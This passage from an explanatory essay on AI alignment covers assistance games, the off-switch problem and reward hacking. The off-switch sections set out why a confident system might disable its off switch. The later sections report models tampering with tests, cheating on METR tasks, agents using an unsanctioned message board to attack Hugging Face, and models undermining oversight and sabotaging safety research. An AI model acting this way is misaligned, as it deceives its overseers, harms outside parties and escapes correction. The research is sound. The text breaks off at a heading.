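Researchers can now change what people see without a platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,256 people to install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. Over ten days, the extension showed some people fewer of these posts and others more.

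People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The posts also affected how angry and sad participants felt while using the site. This is good evidence that steering a feed by something other than engagement can measurably affect people. But the outcome is narrow, since someone can feel slightly warmer towards the other party without having a better life. The trial also can't show whether the effect would last.

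Another experiment is relevant to the proposal to correct an objective once it starts to do harm. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm used the site more and held somewhat more conservative views on several issues. People who had switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction.

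The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, including those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This doesn't establish whether that shift made anybody worse off. But if a developer waits for evidence of harm before changing the objective, people's habits and the information they receive may already have adjusted to the old one.

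## Can feedback and a welfare objective be combined?

Each approach already depends on the other. People have to choose a measure of welfare, and they check it against their beliefs about how well people's lives are going. If the accountant scored among the happiest tenth of the population on a questionnaire while she and all her friends said she was miserable, the developer would doubt the questionnaire.

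Ratings are useful as evidence of something else, such as whether the advice was sound. A five-star rating that somebody had paid the accountant to give would look the same in the training data, but no developer would want to train on it. Anderson and colleagues also point out that learning from preferences leaves open which preferences count, whose they are and over what period to measure them. Collecting more ratings doesn't answer these questions.

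What a person says can also be a decision. If the accountant tells the assistant not to send her resignation letter, someone who accepts the objection from paternalism will think the assistant should obey, even if sending the letter would make her happier. Anyone who combines the two approaches has to decide whether to treat her instruction only as information about her welfare or also as a limit on what the system may do.

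### Adding the two scores

The most direct way to combine the two is to add them. The reward becomes *r* + λ*w*, where *r* is a reply's predicted rating, *w* is a forecast of how much it will benefit the user, and λ is the weight on that forecast. In the earlier example, the reply that encouraged the accountant to resign had *r* = 0.85 and *w* = −1, while the reply that asked about her savings had *r* = 0 and *w* = +1. The two replies have equal reward when λ is about 0.42. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exact RLHF solution gives the encouraging reply 9% of the time, compared with 84% when training uses ratings alone.

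However, the developer has no obvious way to choose λ. A high rating also adds to the reward in its own right, so flattery still raises the reward wherever the forecast misses the harm. Adding one signal can also weaken another that was limiting sycophancy, as OpenAI found with its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a structure in which a rating has no value of its own. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the same reward at each step:

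*R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ₕ and *a*ᵣ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person values. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes her actions. Its objective is always her utility, but its estimate of that utility changes. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to get coffee for her rather than for itself.

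In such a game, the accountant's rating is one more action the assistant can learn from. An assistant with an accurate model of how people rate would gain nothing by cheering her up just before asking for a rating, because her good mood would explain the five stars as well as good advice would.

The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that saw her make two paperclips and assumed she had simply chosen the more valuable pair would infer only that θ was above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but a robot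 that recognises this as a sign that she values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Designers should therefore expect people to act differently when they know a system is learning from them. For example, a user might give one star to a reply she found useful, to teach the assistant to ask about money first. A reward model that treated her rating as a measure of the reply's usefulness would score the reply too low.

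Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, built his 2019 book *Human Compatible* around this idea. He argues that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. The objective is then a person's utility, and her feedback is evidence about it. Pursuing this objective amounts to optimising her welfare if a desire theory of welfare is right. A hedonist or a list theorist would say that θ can differ from what is good for her. The basic model also treats θ as fixed, so it doesn't specify how to treat preferences that the assistant itself has changed.

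### Why an uncertain system would accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this framework to analyse when a system would let a person stop it. The system can take an action at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or forbid it.

Suppose the accountant's assistant has drafted her resignation letter and can send it from her email account. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that sending the letter is worth +4 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Sending it without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant shows her the letter first, and she knows what is good for her, she approves it only if sending it would benefit her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4. This is 2 more than sending it without asking, because her veto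 prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2.

Now suppose the developer has given the system a fixed measure of welfare, by which sending the letter is certainly worth +4. Sending it at once yields 4. Asking first also yields 4 if she is sure to approve, but only 3.6 if there is a 10% chance that she refuses. The system therefore never gains by giving her a veto and may lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system certain of a person's preferences does best by deferring to her only if she is perfectly rational.

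The veto is useful because it draws on what she knows. If she approved or refused at random, asking would be worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, and the system would do better to send the letter without asking. Even a system that knew exactly what she valued would have reason to ask if she might know a relevant fact that it didn't, such as a promise to a colleague.

### People who make mistakes

People make mistakes, and a system can misread them. Suppose the accountant gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the letter is good or bad for her. Asking is worth 2.4 − 4.4*e*, which is more than 0.4 as long as *e* is below about 45%. This margin for error shrinks as the system becomes more confident.

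| System's confidence that sending is worth +4 | Value of sending at once | Value of asking if she never errs | Error rate above which sending at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a system should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They conclude that a system has reason to defer when it is uncertain about someone's preferences and that person is good at acting on them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that when people are only partly rational, a system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

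Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this undermines the original purpose. In his example, an assistant is 90% confident that Alice would like an expensive hotel, and she would lose far less if she disliked it than she would gain if she liked it. Booking without asking becomes the better choice once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. Answers can mislead because the line is noisy, but also because people lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves, and a clearer line would not stop them from lying.

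A defender can reply that a system in this position is right not to defer, as with the toddler. Neth agrees that this sounds reasonable if the system began with sensible probabilities about what Alice wants. But assistance games appealed to researchers because nobody knows how to write down human values correctly, and choosing the right starting probabilities is presumably just as hard. If the system starts with strange probabilities, its refusal to defer could be disastrous.

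He also separates listening from obeying. Suppose the system in the resignation example is 99% confident and expects the accountant to err 2% of the time. Sending the letter at once has an expected value of 3.91, while accepting her decision has an expected value of 3.88. If the system could hear her answer without having to follow it, the expected value would still be 3.91, because it would send the letter whatever she said. The system therefore loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it has no reason to obey it.

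The original result also assumes that the system maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Neth notes that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and that a system that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. Each assumption may hold for some future systems, but together they are a weak basis for a guarantee.

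### Deference that runs out

The table also illustrates an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which was responding to Russell's group at Berkeley. As a system learns more about the accountant, it moves down the rows. Once it has learned all it can from her, her veto gives it no new information, and it has no further reason to wait for her. If it expects to reach that point, it may also have a reason to stop her from switching it off before then.

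Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the system's only source of information about her utility. If it had other sources, it might disable the off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

Defenders can answer that a system which has really learned what the accountant values would rarely need her correction. But a system can become confident and still be wrong. Suppose she cares most about working with a particular colleague, and the assistant considers only two possibilities, that she cares most about salary or about a short commute. When she turns down a well-paid job in another city, the assistant becomes more confident that she cares most about the commute. After several such refusals it is nearly certain, and it treats her objection to a job around the corner as a mistake.

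The objection is therefore mainly about the system's model of the person. Learning more should bring the system closer to what she wants if the possibilities it considers include the true answer and it weighs evidence well. If the true answer is missing, the system cannot learn it, and more evidence may only make it more confident in a false one.

A developer can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a system creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident system will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one won't be much use. The loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of actions the system can choose from, so keeping an incentive to defer is probably harder for systems that do complicated work.

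The developer could instead require the accountant's approval before any irreversible step, whatever the system calculates. She would then have a right to veto the step, even when her veto carried no information. This answers the objection from paternalism better than the off-switch game does, because in the game the system defers to her only while her decision is useful evidence. But a system that expects to do better by avoiding the rule has a reason to look for ways around it, and the game was an attempt to remove that reason.

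### Larger games and more people

According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where the robot helped to collect things like lemons. The paper extends the method to building in a Minecraft-like world with around 10^400 possible goals. This is much closer to the variety of things people ask for, although a building in a game is still easier to specify than a good career.

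Any efficient algorithm is also limited in what it can achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who share an objective but know different things, and who interact repeatedly. The paper gives efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best joint plan in hindsight. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

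A system that serves several people has to combine their utilities, and those people may have reason to mislead it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply here too. They study a game in which people first show what they like by choosing among options, and a robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. People have to live with the options they choose during the first stage, so they have less reason to fake a preference than they would if they were only giving a thumbs-up.

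### A redistribution rule trained on votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a system on votes by people who had already experienced the results in a game. In the game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. In the most unequal version, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three receive 2 each.

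The researchers compared their system with three familiar rules. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule gives each player back 1.6 times what they put in. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so a poorer player who gives 2 out of 2 receives as much as a richer player who gives 10 out of 10. The table shows how many coins players would have after one round of the most unequal version if the poorer players contributed everything.

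| Rule | Rich player contributes everything | Rich player contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Rich player 6.4, others 6.4 each | Rich player 12.4, others 2.4 each |
| Libertarian | Rich player 16, others 3.2 each | Rich player 10, others 3.2 each |
| Liberal egalitarian | Rich player 6.4, others 6.4 each | Rich player 10, others 3.2 each |

Under both egalitarian rules, the rich player does better by keeping the coins, and the others then lose half or more of what they could have had. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the inequality. A popular rule would have to encourage the rich player to contribute and also reduce the inequality.

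Training on real people would have cost too much, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. A reinforcement learning system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. The researchers tested the result on new people, added their data to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

In the main test, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a final, paid game. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal version of the game, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie.

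The learned rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The system had learned to please voters, and its rule also achieved a good balance between two plausible measures of their welfare, the total that players earned and how equally they shared it.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) warns that results from simulated economies are only as reliable as the simulated agents. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second rule on virtual players who maximised their own winnings. When endowments were unequal, the rule paid the three poorer players generously and neglected the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer majority. Among 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of real people.

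These votes were better evidence of welfare than most ratings because the voters had tried both options, knew what each had paid them, and had money at stake. In this respect the votes resemble hindsight feedback. The accountant, however, can't work for a year in each of two jobs before choosing between them.

The experiment doesn't show that voting protects minorities in general. The rich player was outnumbered three to one but could hurt the majority by refusing to contribute, so a rule that ignored the rich player's interests lost votes. People who have nothing to withhold lack this protection. In the earlier example with policies P, Q and R, the third person gets nothing under P, and the other two still vote for it. Optimising for votes therefore favours protecting a minority mainly when the majority needs the minority's cooperation. To protect everyone, a developer would have to add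 a minimum level of welfare for each person.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down principles for how a system should behave and have an AI model apply them. In constitutional training, as Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, a model criticises its own outputs against such principles, and developers use the results as training data. Suppose one principle is to put the user's long-term interests before her immediate satisfaction. The model drafts a reply that urges the accountant to resign, notes that the draft ignores her savings, and writes a better one. Training on many such revisions makes replies like the second one more likely. An AI judge can also use the principle to choose between two replies, and developers can train a reward model on its choices as they would on a contractor's.

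This combines the two approaches loosely. People supply the judgement by writing the principle, which can be about welfare, and a one-sentence principle can guide training on far more replies than contractors could read. But the model that applies the principle is given only the reply, so, like the contractor in the earlier example, it can only predict the accountant's welfare.

The result also depends on how the model interprets the words. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for supportiveness, the criteria rewarded agreement with the user. A principle about long-term interests leaves even more to interpretation, because the model has to decide which interests count and how far ahead to look.

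Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. In these documents, and in OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long-term usefulness, the companies publicly state what behaviour they are aiming for. Critics can hold them to these stated aims.

They are much weaker evidence about training. Outsiders can't tell whether a welfare principle affects what a model learns without knowing which signals the company trains on and how it weights them. To find out whether the principle helps anyone, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it and follow the people who used them. Laukkonen and colleagues think that written principles could encode virtues as well as prohibitions, but say that current versions lean towards safety constraints. They also note that even when developers specify the right objective, a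 model may learn a different one that correlated with it during training.

### Letting users choose what flourishing means

In May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed a research programme called positive alignment. They argue that most alignment work so far has been negative, meaning that it trains systems to avoid harmful behaviour. This leaves a wide range of behaviour that is neither harmful nor particularly good for people. For example, an assistant could follow every safety rule while giving the accountant bland encouragement every night for a year that does not help her.

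Positive alignment would give systems something to aim for as well as something to avoid. Its proponents suggest that this could prevent some failures before anyone has identified them. For example, a model that aimed to help people think well might not become sycophantic, so developers would not have to train the sycophancy out afterwards. They support this with an analogy to psychology, where building people's strengths can also reduce their symptoms. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the analogy is not evidence about how models learn.

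The proposal addresses the conflict between feedback and welfare by letting users and communities decide what flourishing means. Some people might choose a system that only follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development or holds them to ethical standards. The accountant could say that she wants a career that leaves time for her friends, and the assistant would help her pursue that instead of a company's idea of a good life. This could also make the advice more effective. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance.

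But her choice is itself a kind of feedback, and she gives it before she knows the consequences. If years with a bad employer have taught her to expect little, she may choose a modest idea of flourishing, and the assistant will then help her achieve only that. The developer also still has to measure whether she is getting what she chose, and a goal like friendship is just as hard to measure when she has chosen it herself.

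The assistant may also influence how a user defines doing well. If training rewards it for how well she does by her own definition, it has an incentive to steer her towards a definition that is easy to satisfy. To prevent this, the developer could keep the conversation in which she sets her goals separate from anything that earns reward, or have somebody else help her set them.

Laukkonen and colleagues don't want systems to satisfy every preference, so someone has to decide which ones are appropriate. They favour many centres of oversight over a single authority, which reduces the risk that one company imposes its values on everybody. But the centres can disagree. Suppose the accountant's religious community holds that a good life means staying close to one's parents, and she wants to take a job abroad. The assistant would discourage her from going if the community had set its goals, but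 would help her leave if she had set them. Letting people choose their own idea of flourishing removes much of the conflict when the choice affects only them, but somebody still has to decide whose choice prevails when it affects others.

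## Why might a system with neither be only weakly aligned?

A developer can train a model on verifiable rewards, such as points for passing software tests, without collecting human ratings or checking how its users fare. The model may still behave well, but it is only weakly aligned in the sense that nothing in its training objective depends on human judgement or human welfare, so its good behaviour must have some other source.

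### The argument

Training favours outputs that score highly on the objective. If the objective contains nothing about people, training favours outputs that are good for people only when they also happen to score well. If a strong optimiser finds a harmful output that scores higher, the harm does not lower the score.

Each part of this argument is open to question. First, few objectives are completely free of human judgement. A software test, for example, records what the programmer wants the software to do. But unlike a rater, who sees the output itself, she writes the test before the system has produced anything, so the test can't account for an output she didn't foresee.

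A model can also behave well for reasons other than its objective. It may have picked up good habits in earlier training, it may be unable to do much harm, or people may be watching it and ready to switch it off. These protections can work well, but the objective doesn't maintain them, and if a good habit lowers reward, further training tends to remove it.

Strong optimisation breaks the link between the score and human interests only if some harmful output scores higher than the good ones and training finds it. This is unlikely when the score comes from a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, because a wrong proof scores nothing, but much more likely when it comes from a set of tests for a large piece of software.

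Ratings and welfare scores are proxies too, so every trained system depends on a correlation with human interests, and a system that uses neither differs only in degree. When people notice a new kind of harm, their ratings change, and a welfare measure may fall, but a software test gives the same result until somebody rewrites it.

### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 1 point when its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The agent can attempt an honest fix, which passes 60% of the time, or tamper with the tests, which works 95% of the time. Tampering earns more points on average, so training favours it, even though it leaves the bug in place for the software's users.

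Suppose a reviewer examines the programs that pass and gives 0 points whenever she finds tampering. If she catches a fraction *c* of it, tampering earns 0.95 × (1 − *c*) on average, which is less than 0.60 when *c* is above 1 − 0.60/0.95, or about 37%. If the developer scores each caught case as −1 instead of 0, the reviewer needs to catch only about 18%.

A measure of harm to the software's users could have the same effect. If every tampered program that passes loses *h* points, tampering earns 0.95 × (1 − *h*), so the honest fix scores higher when *h* is above 0.37.

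| Training signal | Honest fix | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Tests, and a reviewer who catches 20% of tampering | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Tests, and a reviewer who catches 50% of tampering | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Tests, and a penalty of 0.5 for harm to users | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Both remedies are harder to apply than they appear in the table. The developer may be able to trace only one harm in ten to the program that caused it, and the penalty for each traced harm would then have to exceed 3.7 points. The reviewer also has to catch enough of the tampering that is hardest to see. Suppose half the tampering is crude and she catches 90% of it, while the other half is disguised and she catches 10%. She catches 50% overall, but disguised tampering still earns about 0.86, so training favours it over the honest fix.

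However, she doesn't have to examine every program. If she never missed tampering, checking a random half would be enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes correcting training with audits of only some responses, and reports that this reduced reward hacking and increased correctness in simple simulated decision problems. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), other researchers have added a model of human preferences, or a language model that checks whether the output does what the user asked. Both require extra memory and computing during training.

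### Does training teach cheating or inherit it?

The example treats the agent as choosing between two strategies with fixed chances of success. If the agent can also learn which honest fixes will pass, tampering has less of an advantage. Suppose 1% of the starting model's attempts are tampering. Then 0.95% of all attempts are tampering that passes and 59.4% are honest fixes that pass, so tampering makes up about 1.6% of the attempts that earn a reward. Every pass earns the same reward, so when training penalises moving away from the starting model, the exact solution keeps that proportion among passing attempts. The trained agent would tamper in at most 1.6% of cases, however weak the penalty.

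This reassuring result holds only if the model can find an honest fix that passes. If 40% of the tasks are too hard for the model to fix honestly, only tampering earns a reward on those tasks, and strong optimisation favours it there even if it was rare at the start.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested when real training departs from the exact solution. They trained a tiny language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. The checker accepted the right answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors in the checker constant.

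Before this training, wrong answers made up about 12.8% of the answers that earned a reward. When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, though the runs varied widely and half finished below the starting level. Larger training steps could raise the share in either case. When the researchers gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

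Li and colleagues explain this by noting that a model uses the same parameters for all its tasks. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on every problem, and rejecting it makes it less likely. An ordinary bug that passes one weak test should therefore tend to disappear, while a trick that works on many tests can become more common. They propose this as a hypothesis for why earlier studies disagree, and an experiment on multiplication tables can't confirm it for large models.

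It does fit the evidence on ordinary bugs in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, rewarding some for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. After 400 training steps, the copies trained on the weaker tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks. Zhang's preregistered analysis put the gap below 0.75 points.

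Of the 2,821 programs that the weak tests rewarded but that failed the larger set of tests, about 48% contained real bugs. But such programs were as common at the beginning of training as later, and the untrained model already wrote the same ones. Zhang concludes that training probably selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave similar results on the main measurements. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, where there is more opportunity to find ways to exploit the tests.

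In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did find models learning a trick. In their logic puzzles, a model sees descriptions of several trains and has to state a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which is enough to pass a checker that tests only whether each train gets the right label. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and ran the same answer again, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

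Of the models tested, only those trained on verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, produced such lists. They produced 40 in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half, as one would expect if models cheat mainly where honest attempts fail. GPT-5-mini produced none when set to reason briefly, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest.

These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't alone show that verifiable rewards were the cause. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained two identical models, one with the ordinary checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. The gap between apparent and real success grew in the first model and stayed near zero in the second. Logic puzzles about trains are a narrow test, but the reward clearly caused the shortcut here.

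The experiment also shows that a better automatic check can fix the problem without human feedback or a measure of welfare. Likewise, the developer of the coding agent could prevent that kind of tampering by locking the test files. Where somebody can say exactly what counts as doing the task, improving the check may be cheaper and more reliable than hiring reviewers. But somebody still has to notice the behaviour first and judge that it exploits a loophole.

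*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as an inevitable consequence of optimising a compressed version of what people want. Zhang's results suggest that this claim is too strong for small models and short training. It is more plausible for capable systems doing long tasks, where there are many more ways to score well.

### Cheating by models in 2026

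METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out.

The cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR regards neither figure as robust and warns that instructions and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

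Long tasks seem particularly prone to the problem. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites a METR finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the word "cheating" without assuming an intention to deceive, but warns that the behaviour could mislead users when they can't easily tell whether a task has succeeded.

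Cheating can also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be working separately, used an unsanctioned message board. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

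The incident resembles the coding example on a much larger scale. The score was supposed to measure skill, but the agents pursued the score itself and harmed a company whose interests it did not include. Nobody has established that training on verifiable rewards caused this behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

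The developers of these models also gave them other alignment training, so the models are not pure cases of a system with neither signal. That training evidently didn't prevent the cheating, but the models might have cheated more without it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that, in mixed training, some human feedback is not enough to make up for a reward that models can earn by cheating.

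### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether models that learn to cheat on some tasks also misbehave in other ways. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable checks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to undermine oversight and sabotaged safety research. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

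Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model already trained to act as an assistant. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to exploit them. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually did so almost every time. As it cheated more, it also did worse on tests of other misbehaviour, such as whether it would frame a colleague to expand its own role. This change did not appear in runs where the model never learned to cheat or where the instructions described cheating as acceptable, although another replication they mention found no benefit from such instructions.

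Before the model learned to cheat, they then tried to change its view of cheating by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model described cheating more favourably, but after it learned to cheat, its average misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The researchers suggest that the documents failed to override the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

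The replication can't show how often cheating arises on its own, because the model received hints and faced tests that an honest program might not pass. But it suggests that the damage from a bad reward may extend beyond the outputs the reward favours. A developer who saw a coding assistant's tampered tests as a tolerable nuisance could find that the same assistant had become less trustworthy with the accountant's letter of resignation.

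### Sales, votes and engagement

Many commercial objectives refer to people without measuring their welfare. A sale depends on a customer's choice, but it doesn't record the customer's judgment of whether the advertisement was honest or measure what the purchase did for them. The same is true of engagement, as in Facebook's ranking of posts by comments and reshares.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version the majority chose. The next table gives results for one method, in which they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.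 Another language model judged how many messages were harmful, and human checks supported its accuracy.

| Model and task | Wins against the untrained model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales (misrepresentation) | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales (misrepresentation) | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections (disinformation) | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
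| Llama, elections (disinformation) | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media (disinformation) | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media (disinformation) | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more persuasive and more often harmful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell. When populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour are also counted, harm rose in nine of ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. For example, Llama misrepresented the product in roughly three more sales pitches per thousand.

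The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not test whether this left those people worse off.

This case is less clear than that of the coding agent, because choosing the better of two messages is close to ordinary human feedback. But a signal can depend on people's choices and still not protect them. A customer who doesn't know that the seller invented a product's material has no reason to reject the pitch. If a sale counts as human judgement, human judgement in the objective is not much of a safeguard. If it doesn't, whether a system counts as having human feedback depends on what people are choosing and what they know.

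### Models that only imitate text

Before alignment training, a language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Nobody rates its writing or measures the effect on readers. The model may already carry human norms, though, since people wrote the text it learned from. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, agree that a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning at this stage, along with whatever values the text contains.

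The argument about strong optimisation applies only weakly to a model trained just to predict text. Training on a reward pushes a model towards whatever behaviour scores highest, whereas a text predictor scores best by matching what people write. If 1% of the programmers in its training text tampered with their tests, a perfect imitator in the same situations would tamper about 1% of the time, and more training would not push that figure towards 100%.

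A model that only imitates human text is weakly aligned because people write all sorts of things. Aydin and colleagues call such a model a "mixture of personas", any of which the right context can bring out. The same model might write like a careful adviser after one opening and like a swindler after another. Even when the text contains no bad intentions, imitating it isn't the same as helping the user. For example, GPT-3 answered a request for a story with more requests for stories.

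The objection is right that human text supplies a good deal of alignment, which probably helps explain why a modest amount of feedback could turn GPT-3 into a useful assistant. But later training on an exploitable reward can move a model away from the norms it learned from text. In Jose and Stastny's explanation, what the model has learned about cheating may even help one bad habit lead to others.

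Aydin and colleagues propose strengthening the starting point by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single narrator who learns good values along with facts. Their paper reports no experiments. Rewriting the text this way would also bring human judgement back in, since somebody would have to choose the values.

### Chess programs and autopilots

A system with neither human ratings nor a measure of welfare can still be safe. A chess program, for example, needs neither. It can only choose legal moves, and no legal move hurts anyone, so it would be safe even if it optimised perfectly.

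An autopilot is a harder case because its actions can kill people. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) point out that an autopilot makes its calculations without needing to represent the passengers. Its safety comes from engineers who understand the aircraft, set limits on what the autopilot may do and test it thoroughly. They can do this because the task is narrow enough to describe in advance. Khamassi and colleagues think a conversational system is different in kind because people ask it about matters where human values are at stake.

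These tools are weakly aligned but still safe to use. Weak alignment describes where good behaviour comes from, and limits on a system's actions can be a good source. The tools stay safe only while those limits remain in place. If a developer gave a chess agent access to the computer that records the position, editing the record might become the easiest way to win. The coding agent has this kind of access from the start, because writing software requires access to files.

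### Norms for a role

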